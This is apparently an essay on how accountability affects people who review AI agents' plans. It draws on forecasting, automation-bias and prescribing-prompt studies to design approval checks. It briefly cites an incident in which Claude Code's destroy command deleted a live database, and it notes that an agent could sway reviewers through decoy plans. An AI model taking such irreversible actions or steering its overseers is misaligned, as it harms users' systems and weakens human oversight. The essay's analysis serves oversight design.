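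Process accountability made the written reasons more persuasive. Readers changed their forecasts after about 106 of every 1,000 readings when the writer was accountable for process, compared with 82 when the writer was accountable for results. Across the groups, 85% of the changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer was in. Readers therefore gained more in total from the process group's reasons, but only because they acted on them more often.

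This is good news for an organisation that wants its reviewers to learn from each other. It's less reassuring for a manager who reads a reviewer's reasons to judge whether an approval was sound, because the forecasters who wrote the most persuasive reasons were, as a group, the least accurate.

The tournament weakens the case for preferring process accountability everywhere, but it doesn't overturn the laboratory findings. Chang and colleagues could try only one version of each kind of accountability, and better guidelines might have helped the process group. In most of the earlier experiments, a sound method led fairly reliably to a good answer, and participants had no time to discover a better method. The forecasters, by contrast, had ten months and plenty of scores to learn from.

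### Tasks that reward explicit rules

The kind of task also seems to matter. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) asked people to make judgments from several clues. Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability in simpler tasks, where each clue had the same effect whatever the others showed, so people could work out a rule for each one. It had no such advantage in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on another.

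Reviewing an agent's plan can involve both risks that add up and risks that arise only in combination. A reviewer might reasonably treat a plan as riskier if it touches a live system, and riskier still if nobody can undo it. But the command that destroyed Grigorev's database would have been harmless if the state file had listed only test resources. A reviewer who checks the command and the file separately, each against its own rule, could miss the danger of combining them.

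When Sluga repeated the simpler task, the advantage of process accountability was about half as large as in the original study, and the evidence for it was much less clear. People who answered for their process seemed better able to state what they had learned about the task. However, their confidence was no better calibrated than that of people who answered for results, whereas Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had reported better calibration under process accountability.

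Other recent studies have also found little effect. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* states its result in its title. In the two experiments of *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023), neither kind of accountability changed people's loss aversion. Sluga notes that the field has almost no published independent replications. The laboratory case for process accountability may therefore rest on effects that are smaller than they first appeared, or absent.

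Having to defend a method could also do harm on some tasks. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which process accountability made people more susceptible to the decoy effect, where adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. An agent that offers its preferred plan next to a clumsier version could benefit from this, even without any intention to mislead. The reviewer could truthfully write that she compared the plans and chose the better one, even though she should have rejected both.

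Sluga raises a similar worry about simple rules. In many uncertain settings, a rule that uses only the most informative clue predicts at least as well as a method that weighs every clue. People who have to justify their decisions may avoid such a rule because it looks lazy. "I reject anything that deletes data unless there is a tested backup" might be an excellent rule for a busy reviewer, but a grader who rewards long explanations would mark it down.

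### Predictable tasks and quick feedback

Process accountability makes most sense when the organisation already knows which method works. If comparing the configuration file with the list of servers nearly always reveals a bad deletion, the organisation should hold the engineer accountable for making the comparison, whatever the outcome. Chang and colleagues add that the more precisely an organisation can define such a procedure, the more easily it can hand the job to an algorithm. A script could make the comparison in a second, and the engineer could then spend her ten minutes on something the script can't check.

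Outcome accountability is more useful when nobody is sure which method works, or when the right method keeps changing, because it leaves people free to abandon a poor rule, although they may also abandon a good one. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which Patil and colleagues describe, people who were accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use a decision rule the experimenters had given them, and looked for something better instead. Doing the same in an organisation whose safety checks are sound could be dangerous.

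People also need enough clear results to learn from. The forecasters had more than 130 questions with definite answers, and most of the outcome group's advantage appeared only later in the tournament. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the advantage would survive with fewer opportunities to learn. A reviewer who finds out about one bad approval a year has very few such opportunities.

### The main objection to each

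Process accountability can reward reviewers for following a checklist. A reviewer can open the file, tick the box for opening it and write two correct sentences about it without asking whether the plan makes sense. If the plan then goes wrong, she can use the checklist as an excuse. Tetlock's work on known audiences suggests that she becomes more likely to review this way as she learns what her graders want. Stricter grading can help, but the tournament had many trained, independent graders, and they still did not give their high marks to the most accurate group.

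Outcome accountability punishes people for bad luck. Baron and Hershey (1988) argue that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality. Suppose the engineer makes every reasonable check before she approves a deletion, but a fault in the cloud provider's software then destroys the wrong server. She decided well and should decide the same way next time, while a colleague who checked nothing decided badly even if nothing went wrong. An organisation that judges both by results would blame the engineer but not her colleague.

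Luck tends to even out over many decisions, and Chang and colleagues could rely on this because every forecast eventually received a score. Organisations that can't observe the outcome they care about often use a substitute. Sluga warns that a poor substitute can distort behaviour as much as a bad process rule. A company that counts complaints about approved plans, for instance, may teach its reviewers to approve whatever nobody will complain about.

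### Results that nobody sees

Outcome accountability is harder to use with plan reviewers than with forecasters, because a reviewer's decision determines whether there will be any result to observe. North Korea will or won't test a missile regardless of what a forecaster predicts. But when a reviewer rejects a plan, the agent never carries it out, so nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. A flaw in a plan she approves will usually stay hidden as well.

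The reviewer from the earlier example, who sees 100 plans including 10 flawed ones, approves 7 of the flawed plans when she is careless and 4 when she judges better. Suppose she sees this many plans each month and one in ten of the flawed plans she approves causes visible harm. She then has a 48% chance of a month without incidents if she is careless and a 66% chance if she judges better, so a month without incidents is very weak evidence of good reviewing. Over a year she could expect about eight incidents if she is careless and about five if she judges better, but luck could still hide the difference.

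If reviewers are held accountable only for visible harm, they can always protect themselves by rejecting a plan, since no one can show that it would have worked. If they are also held accountable for delays, approval may become the safer choice for them, because no one sees the harm that a rejection prevented.

An organisation could obtain some of the missing results by running a random sample of plans, including rejected ones, on an isolated copy of the system. Reviewers could estimate the probability that each plan is flawed and receive a Brier score on the sample. If 10 in every 100 plans are flawed, a reviewer who writes "10%" on every plan without opening any of them scores 0.18, which looks far better than any score in the tournament. A reviewer's score is therefore informative only when compared with that baseline.

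Such checks are expensive, so most plans would still have no known result, and the organisation could judge only the process used to review them. Near misses could make that judgement more useful, for example when an agent's command would have deleted live data but failed for lack of permission. In an experiment by Markman and Tetlock, people who answered for their process reacted more strongly to near misses than people who answered for results, and put less money into investments that had nearly failed. A reviewer judged only on results could count the blocked deletion as a success, while one who has to explain her process has more reason to ask why she approved the plan.

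The hybrid group is the most promising model for plan approval, because its members were about as accurate as the outcome group and their written reasons persuaded readers almost as often as the process group's. A company could grade reviewers on their reasons for ordinary plans and on their accuracy for the sample with known results. The tournament's blind grading would be harder to copy. Its raters could judge an argument without seeing the forecast, but a reason that begins "this command is safe because" reveals the reviewer's decision.

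## Pilots, students and doctors held responsible while using automated advice

Someone reviewing an AI agent's plan starts with a recommendation, unlike the forecasters, who had to work out their own probabilities. Pilots have long worked this way, with computers that monitor the instruments and suggest what to do. In the 1990s psychologists began to test whether accountability makes people check such a computer more carefully. Newer experiments examine similar questions with people who choose job applicants or diagnose patients with an AI's help.

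### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Suppose a cockpit computer monitors the engines and warns the pilot of any trouble. If the oil pressure drops and the computer doesn't report it, a pilot who is waiting for a warning may not notice the gauge, which is an omission error. If the computer falsely reports an engine fire and the pilot shuts down the engine despite a normal temperature reading, that is a commission error.

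An engineer reviewing an agent's plan can make both kinds of error. She makes an omission error if the agent's summary leaves out a firewall change and she doesn't spot it in the plan. She makes a commission error if the agent recommends deleting the servers and she agrees, although the configuration file shows that one of them is in use.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often 80 students made these errors on a simulated flight task. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always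 accurate.

The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who flew without it. Students with the monitor followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the accurate instruments were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

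The monitor still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the monitor was correct and about 6 fewer right on the 12 where it was wrong. That is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally harmful, but the same pattern could be very harmful for a company whose agent is right about hundreds of test servers and wrong about one live database.

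The students relied heavily on the monitor even though they underestimated how reliable it was. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Making reviewers more sceptical of an agent may therefore not be enough to make them check its plans.

### Accountable students and accountable pilots

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some students on a simulated flight task accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. These students checked the automated advice more and made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable.

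The conditions were favourable for accountability. The students knew before they started what they would have to answer for, and checking took little more than a glance at another part of the screen. Accountability only had to make errors unpleasant enough for that glance to seem worthwhile. The engineer's check takes ten minutes, so the same pressure might not be enough to make her do it.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who had reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

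That second finding is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and double-check out of habit, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. Pilots who had checked a lot could also have concluded from their own behaviour that they must have felt accountable. And researchers are more likely to find a pattern by chance when they look for one after their planned comparison has shown no effect. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported a similar link between perceived accountability and less automation bias in a simulated cockpit, and the first two doubts apply to it too.

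Asking pilots for an explanation may have failed because they already answer to an airline and a regulator, and are usually aboard the aircraft themselves. An experimenter's request adds little to that. A new line on the approval form may have just as little effect on an experienced engineer who already feels responsible for a live system.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who had shut down an engine after a false fire warning might sincerely recall a high temperature reading that never appeared. Written reasons could contain the same mistake. An engineer who writes her reasons after approving a deletion might state that the file listed only test servers, and believe it, because she had expected it to.

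Researchers were slow to follow up this work. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability among people working with automation, including the 2000 experiment. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes another small experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat using an automated aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

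Wilkins tested whether accountability would work with no authority figure in the room, which is how most people approve an agent's requests. Forty people played a computer game alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their own and their partner's scores. However, Wilkins compared eleven measures, and the people expecting an interview did not feel significantly better prepared to justify their choices. Telling the others that nobody was collecting data may also have given them a reason not to try.

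### A responsibility notice for people choosing job applicants

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, studied something closer to the notice a company might put on an approval screen. They asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated everyone's suitability. The researchers had planted three errors in the ratings for each job. Two applicants scored too well although they lacked an essential requirement, and one scored too badly because the dashboard had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening each applicant's page.

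One group read only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

The responsibility notice made people more inclined to say they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible for the decision. They averaged 3.50 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 in the basic group. But their recorded clicks showed no reliable increase in checking. For the first job, they opened about 10.5 of the most detailed pages on applicants, against 8.3 in the basic group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also did not choose better, picking an average of 4.16 suitable applicants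 out of five for the first job and 4.19 for the second, while the basic group picked 4.10 and 4.46.

The warning about errors had more effect. People who read it opened about 15.2 detailed pages for the first job, and for the second they spent longer reading the applicants' answers to a personality questionnaire. They also thought more highly of their own decisions than the basic group did of theirs. Yet they didn't choose significantly better applicants. A company that relied on click counts or its recruiters' own opinions would have concluded that the warning had improved their decisions.

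The experiment could have missed a real benefit. The average score was above four out of five in every group, which left little room for improvement. Each group also had only about 30 people, so the results are compatible with the responsibility notice making people open anything from four fewer detailed pages to eight more. Participants who opened more pages chose better applicants, which suggests that checking helped, though more able or motivated people may have done both.

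Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people may have felt responsible for the outcome of their decision, whereas earlier studies found benefits mainly from responsibility for the process. This doesn't fit the notice very well, because the notice told people to expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the basic group may have felt accountable too, since people in laboratories expect someone to evaluate them anyway. A paragraph of legal text may also be a weak way to make people feel they will have to explain themselves, as Schillemans found when some participants overlooked his notice.

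### Judging a case before the AI does

Changing the order of people's work might do more than telling them that they are responsible. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of order in two experiments with members of the public, who did not have to account for their answers. Participants read witness statements about a crime and rated the probability that the defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI, which they could confirm or modify. Some saw it before giving their own judgment and others saw it afterwards.

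In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three cases, and the AI's assessment of the last one contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. After the first group had seen the assessment and decided whether to confirm it, only 43.2% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

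Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong answer, so most of those who missed the right one must have chosen "medium". They doubted the AI's assessment enough to change it but not enough to choose the answer the evidence supported. An approval screen typically has no "medium" option, so a reviewer who is half-persuaded by an agent's argument has to either approve or reject the plan.

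The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer evidence. The AI was wrong about three of the cases. People who judged these cases before seeing the AI's assessment again gave better answers than people who had already seen it. For example, when the witnesses pointed to innocence, the people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, against 28 in the other group. But after they saw the AI's assessments, only 31.3% of them got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

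Forming a view first therefore led people to a better judgment, but they didn't stick to it. Accountability might help them stick to it, because in Tetlock's experiment on political opinions, accountable people who had already taken a position spent their effort defending it. Such defensiveness is usually a fault, but it could protect a sound first judgment from bad advice. It would also lead people to reject good advice when their first judgment was wrong, so whether it helped overall would depend on how often the AI was right when it disagreed with the person.

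### Ninety-six doctors and four ways of assigning responsibility

Liu and Wu (2026) combined the two ideas in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They had doctors form a view before seeing an AI's advice, and varied what they told the doctors about who was responsible.

The researchers recruited 105 licensed physicians in China through an online platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each of four groups. Everyone diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from questions in the national medical licensing examination. For each case, the doctor gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. The doctor then saw a diagnosis and a rationale from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). If the two diagnoses matched, the doctor moved on to the next case. If they differed, the doctor could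 keep or revise the original diagnosis, and then rated their confidence again.

The control group received no special instruction. Before starting, the other doctors read a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers. Doctors in the full-responsibility group bore all of it, while those in the equal-responsibility group shared it with the developers. In the group Liu and Wu call dynamic, prompts about accountability appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

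| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Telling doctors that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference to their accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one more wrong diagnosis in ten cases to about one more correct one, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. But it doesn't support the idea that reviewers will examine advice more carefully just because a policy makes them solely liable. Liu and Wu contrast this result with the legal doctrine of the "captain of the ship", which holds the doctor in charge responsible.

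The dynamic group got about 7.2 out of ten cases right, compared with 5.9 in the control group. With 24 doctors in each group, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 cases, and small experiments that find a clear effect tend to overestimate it. The equal-responsibility group was less accurate than the control group, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People may try less hard when they share responsibility (diffusion of responsibility), but Liu and Wu did not measure whether this happened.

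The prompts reminded the doctors who was responsible, but the doctors did not have to explain their diagnoses to anyone, so these were also not full tests of accountability. A system that actually sent disagreements to a senior colleague might have a stronger or different effect.

### What the doctors changed

The four groups did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their first diagnoses, so the differences must have arisen after the doctors saw the AI's advice. Doctors in the dynamic and equal-responsibility groups agreed with the AI's reasoning more often than the other doctors did, and revised their diagnoses more often. This was associated with better diagnoses in the dynamic group but worse ones in the equal-responsibility group.

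The best explanation would be that the prompts made doctors better at accepting the AI's corrections when they were right and rejecting them when they were wrong. Confirming this would require separate results for the cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, but Liu and Wu report neither these nor the AI's accuracy. If the AI was usually right, some of the dynamic group's gain could have come from following it more often rather than from checking it better. That would not explain why the equal-responsibility group did worse, since its members changed their minds about as often.

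It is also curious that doctors in the dynamic group found the work less demanding than the control group did, since more careful checking should feel like more effort. The prompts may have helped them see which cases needed attention, or they may have felt comfortable accepting the AI's answer.

The wording of the prompts, rather than their timing, may have made the difference. Liu and Wu showed the groups different statements at the start and different prompts before the final diagnosis, so the dynamic group's messages differed in wording as well as timing. To isolate the timing, a future experiment could use identical wording for two groups, showing it to one on every case and to the other only after a disagreement.

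### How Liu and Wu calculated calibration

The calibration figures probably mean less than they appear to, though they look even more impressive than the accuracy figures. Liu and Wu rescaled each confidence rating from 0 to 1 and scored a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They define calibration as the absolute difference between the confidence rating and the diagnosis score, so lower is better.

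Suppose that a doctor diagnoses seven cases out of ten correctly, with a confidence of 0.7 in each diagnosis. If a correct diagnosis counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, confidence differs from the outcome by 0.3 in the seven correct cases and by 0.7 in the three wrong ones, so the average difference is 0.42. But if confidence and outcomes are averaged before they are compared, both averages are 0.7 and the difference is 0.

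The dynamic group's figure of 0.040 almost certainly comes from comparing averages. About 28% of the group's final diagnoses were wrong. To reach 0.040 case by case, the doctors would have had to be completely confident in every correct diagnosis and rate their confidence in the wrong ones below 2 out of 7 on average. This is unlikely, because few doctors would submit a diagnosis they had so little confidence in.

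If so, the figure shows that the doctors knew roughly how many cases they had got right, but not that they knew which ones. A reviewer of plans mostly needs to know which of her judgments are likely to be wrong, because that tells her where to spend her ten minutes. An engineer who correctly believes that 90% of her approvals are sound is perfectly calibrated on this measure, even if she has no idea which 10% are not.

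The measure does help explain what went wrong in the equal-responsibility group. These doctors were right about half the time, but a gap of 0.383 implies that their average confidence was probably close to 0.9. Sharing responsibility with the AI seems to have made them much too confident.

### Prompts that wait for a disagreement

The dynamic prompts depended on the doctor disagreeing with the AI, which was possible because the system had asked for the doctor's own diagnosis first. A reviewer who reads the agent's request, finds it plausible and clicks "approve" has formed no view of her own that the plan could conflict with, so the prompt would never appear. It also would not appear if she and the agent had made the same mistake, as when Grigorev and Claude Code both assumed that the destroy command would remove only the unneeded resources.

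A company could make reviewers form their own view before they see the agent's argument. The approval screen might ask the engineer which servers she thinks the team no longer needs, then compare her answer with the agent's list. This is more work than judging a ready-made proposal. At ten minutes each, thirty requests would take five hours, and she would soon start to guess, so the company would have to limit the question to the riskiest requests or a random sample.

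A script could sometimes supply the disagreement instead. If the agent writes that a command will delete four test servers but the script finds five names on the list, the screen could show the engineer the fifth name with a prompt to explain it. She would know where to look without needing a prior opinion. This would differ from what Liu and Wu tested, and it would work only for flaws that a script can detect.

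Any such prompt may also become less effective with repeated use. Liu and Wu warn that doctors could tire of the alerts, and each of their participants saw at most ten cases, which may be too few to show this. Prompts that appear only after a disagreement should stay effective longer than ones that appear every time, provided that disagreements are rare and usually matter.

### When following the AI is easier to defend

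So far, accountability has at worst made no difference, but it could also make people defer to the AI more. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, consider managers who prepare figures for outsiders. They argue that the benefits of accountability may have limits, because people who try to anticipate what a third party prefers sometimes make worse decisions. A manager who expects outsiders to value an algorithm's advice has a reason to follow it even when her own judgment is better.

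Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI and expects twice as much blame for overruling it wrongly as for following it wrongly. Let *p* be the probability that she is right and the AI is wrong, as she judges it. If she follows the AI, her expected blame is *p* × 1. If she overrules it, her expected blame is (1 − *p*) × 2. Overruling carries less expected blame only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. A doctor who is 60% sure of her own diagnosis would therefore minimize blame by giving the patient the AI's diagnosis, although she thinks it is probably wrong. Feeling more accountable will make her more likely to choose the option with less expected blame.

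If the doctor's audience distrusts AI, the same calculation reverses. Suppose she expects twice as much blame for wrongly following the AI as for wrongly overruling it. To minimize blame, she should overrule it whenever she thinks her own judgment has more than a one-third chance of being right, even though this means rejecting a good deal of sound advice. This is the problem of the known audience again, since she can satisfy her judges by guessing what they think of AI.

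None of the experiments with pilots, recruiters or doctors was set up to detect this kind of deference. The closest evidence, from Liu and Wu, mildly suggests the opposite, since doctors who bore full responsibility agreed with the AI less often than doctors who shared responsibility. But those doctors had no audience to satisfy, unlike a doctor who might face a hospital committee when the AI's correct diagnosis is in the patient's file.

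Some organisations already make it harder to disagree with automated advice than to accept it. Agudo and colleagues based their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. If an official wants to change an estimate, someone else has to validate the change. Officials accept the estimate 96.8% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. Much of this agreement may be justified, since most prisoners may be low-risk and correctly rated. But an official who doubts a high rating has to persuade a colleague before changing it.

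## Doctors who must justify a prescription in writing

Changing a RisCanvi estimate takes more effort than accepting it. American researchers have built a similar imbalance into doctors' software to discourage unnecessary treatments and tests. When an order departs from guidelines, the software prompts the clinician to enter a reason that colleagues can see, called an accountable justification. Several trials have tested this prompt in doctors' everyday practice for a year or more.

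The first trials dealt with antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and similar infections. Viruses cause most of these infections, so antibiotics usually don't help, and they can cause side effects and contribute to bacterial resistance. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), the protocol for the main trial, suggests that teaching doctors the guidelines has limited effect because many already know them. A doctor may prescribe anyway because the patient expects to leave with something. The engineer with the duplicate servers has a similar problem, since she already knows she ought to compare the two lists.

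### How the prompt works

The protocol sets out these steps:

1. The doctor orders an antibiotic in the patient's electronic record and enters a diagnosis that doesn't call for one, such as a cold, acute bronchitis or flu. This triggers an alert, unless the record lists a condition, such as heart failure, that might make the guideline less relevant to that patient.
2. The alert briefly states the guideline for that diagnosis.
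3. A doctor who still wants to prescribe ticks a box and types a reason into an empty field. The alert offers no ready-made reasons to choose from.
4. The alert warns that the reason will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it.
5. If the doctor types nothing, the record will read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".
6. The doctor can cancel the order instead. No reason is then necessary, and nothing appears in the record.

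The software does not block the prescription. The worst immediate consequence for the doctor is an embarrassing line in a file that a colleague might never open.

Persell and colleagues expected the prompt to work in several ways. The guideline reminds doctors what the profession recommends, and doctors know their peers can see the reason they give. The prompt also makes "no antibiotic" the default, the choice that takes no extra effort. People may also worry less about a default, because they tend to regret harmful actions more than harmful omissions. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) adds that typing a reason can slow doctors down and give them a moment to reconsider. A trial of the whole prompt can't separate these effects.

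A version for the engineer might appear only when she approves a command that deletes data without a tested backup. It would show either her reason or "no reason given" next to her name. She could reject the command without writing anything.

### The antibiotic trial

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) ran the main trial, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, with 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. For 18 months, each practice received none, some or all of three interventions, chosen at random.

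In practices with the written-justification prompt, clinicians prescribed antibiotics inappropriately in 23.2% of the relevant visits at the start and 5.2% at the end. The rate in control practices also fell, from 24.1% to 13.1%. The difference between the two trends was 7.0 percentage points, or about one fewer unnecessary prescription in every 14 visits. That is a large effect for a text box, but most of the 18-point fall would probably have happened without it. Hedt and Gersema write in *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work if adopted long term* that the successful interventions reduced inappropriate prescribing by 16 to 18 points compared with the control group. However, the 18-point figure is the fall within the justification practices, without subtracting the 11-point fall in the control practices.

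The clinicians in the control practices had reasons to improve. They had volunteered for a study of these infections, were paid to take part, and had the same online course on the guidelines as everyone else.

A pilot at one Chicago clinic suggests that influences other than the justification prompt can be powerful. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomly assigned the same three interventions among 28 clinicians. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits in the year before the pilot to 5.2% during it, but it fell at least as far among clinicians without the prompt as among those with it. The odds ratio for the prompt was 0.98, where 1 would mean no difference, though with so few clinicians the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.42 to 2.29.

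Persell and colleagues think the clinicians may have changed their behaviour because they knew researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). Clinicians with and without the prompt also worked in the same clinic and could have influenced each other. The main trial guarded against such influence by assigning whole practices, each in its own building.

Without a comparison group, the prompt at the Chicago clinic would have seemed very effective. A company that adds a required reason to every approval form and then sees fewer bad approvals could likewise give the requirement too much credit, because its reviewers will also have heard that management is worried about bad approvals.

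The other two interventions in the main trial required no writing. One, suggested alternatives, showed the clinician a list of other treatments and leaflets that might satisfy a patient who wanted something. It had no statistically significant effect. The other, peer comparison, sent clinicians regular emails comparing their rate of unnecessary prescribing with that of the best tenth of their peers. The subject line read either "You are a top performer" or "You are not a top performer". These emails reduced prescribing about as much as the written justifications did.

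Peer comparison holds people accountable for a series of decisions without making them explain any, so its success suggests that written justification may not be essential. But it works only if someone can count the bad decisions. The researchers could identify unnecessary prescriptions from the diagnosis code because guidelines already specified which diagnoses didn't warrant the drug. A software company has no similar code for bad approvals, so it would have to plant flaws in some plans or recheck a sample of approvals before it could compare reviewers.

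### When the prompts stopped

The researchers switched off all three interventions and looked at the practices again a year later. Hedt and Gersema report these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Control practices | about 14% | about 12% |

The gap between the justification practices and the controls shrank from about 8 points to about 2, while the gap for peer comparison shrank from about 9 points to about 6. These comparisons are rough, because some practices had received both interventions and lost both at once.

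If writing reasons had taught the doctors to think differently about antibiotics, more of the benefit should have lasted after the text box was removed. The loss suggests they were mostly responding to the prompt itself, either because it was a nuisance or because they expected colleagues to read what they wrote. The follow-up paper suggests that peer comparison lasted better partly because it never depended on a prompt in the record. Doctors may also have come to see careful prescribing as part of who they were.

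A company therefore shouldn't expect a month of written reasons to cure its reviewers of shallow approval for good.

### The opioid trial

*Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) tested the prompt on opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. The trial covered 48 practices in Pennsylvania and Utah and included 22,616 patients who had a new headache or new pain in the back, joints or muscles, and who had not received an opioid in the previous year.

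In all the practices, an alert showed a short guideline whenever a clinician ordered an opioid for such a patient. Some practices also asked for a written reason that would be visible in the record, some sent monthly emails comparing clinicians with their peers, and some did both.

| What clinicians received | Patients prescribed an opioid at the first visit |
|---|---|
| Guideline only | 4.2% |
| Guideline and written justification | 3.6% |
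| Guideline and peer comparison | 2.6% |
| All three | 1.9% |

These raw figures favour both interventions, but prescribing also varied a lot between practices and health systems. After Kraemer and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect of written justification was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.18), but the effect of peer comparison was (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.96).

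The trial doesn't settle whether written justification reduced opioid prescribing. Applied to the 4.2% prescribing rate in the guideline-only practices, the interval for written justification gives a rate between about 2.0% and 4.9%, so the prompt might have halved prescribing or slightly increased it. This interval also overlaps so much with the one for peer comparison that the trial doesn't show that peer comparison works better.

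Practices assigned to receive peer comparison emails seem to have prescribed less from the beginning of the trial, even though the emails didn't start until May 2019, several months in. The odds ratio before the emails was already 0.60, although with fewer patients it was not quite significant. Clinicians may have changed their habits because they knew the emails were coming. These practices may also have prescribed less anyway, but the researchers couldn't obtain reliable data from before the trial to check.

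### Why the opioid prompt may have done less

Unlike the original prompt, the opioid prompt did not record when a clinician gave no justification, because the groups that governed the practices' software asked the researchers to leave that out. If doctors dislike having "no justification" in a patient's file, this omission would weaken the prompt. However, the Chicago pilot included the line and found no effect either.

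There was also much less prescribing left to prevent. Earlier data from one of the health systems had suggested that 15 to 20% of such patients would receive an opioid, but only 3.1% did. By then, clinicians were facing state, federal and insurer campaigns against opioids, and they had perhaps already stopped writing the prescriptions that were hardest to defend.

Perhaps the most important difference between the trials is their control groups. Control practices in the antibiotic trial had no alert, so that trial measured the combined effect of the interruption, the guideline and the request for a reason. In the opioid trial, every practice had the interruption and the guideline, and only the request for a reason varied. The opioid trial is therefore the better test of written justification itself, and much of the benefit in the antibiotic trial may have come from the interruption and the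 guideline.

Across all versions of the alert, clinicians went ahead with the prescription in 394 of 447 recorded cases (88.1%). They opened the attached list of alternatives in only 13. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that the clinicians had already considered other options and decided before entering the order. If so, the request for a reason came too late to improve the decision, as it did for the people in Tetlock's experiment who marked their positions before writing down their thoughts.

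Patients in the justification practices were about as likely as other patients to progress to more than three months of opioids, with no detectable difference after adjustment. A prompt on the first prescription does little to restrain whichever doctor the patient sees at the next visit.

Lussier, Hamm and colleagues (2025) interviewed 77 clinicians from the trial for *Clinician perceptions of electronic health record and email nudge interventions*. The clinicians liked both interventions and thought they should continue in order to help high prescribers, but didn't feel that either had directly changed their own prescribing. They could well be right about themselves, since most of them rarely prescribed opioids. But people are often poor judges of what influences them, so a survey of reviewers wouldn't settle whether an approval prompt works.

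### Unnecessary tests in older patients

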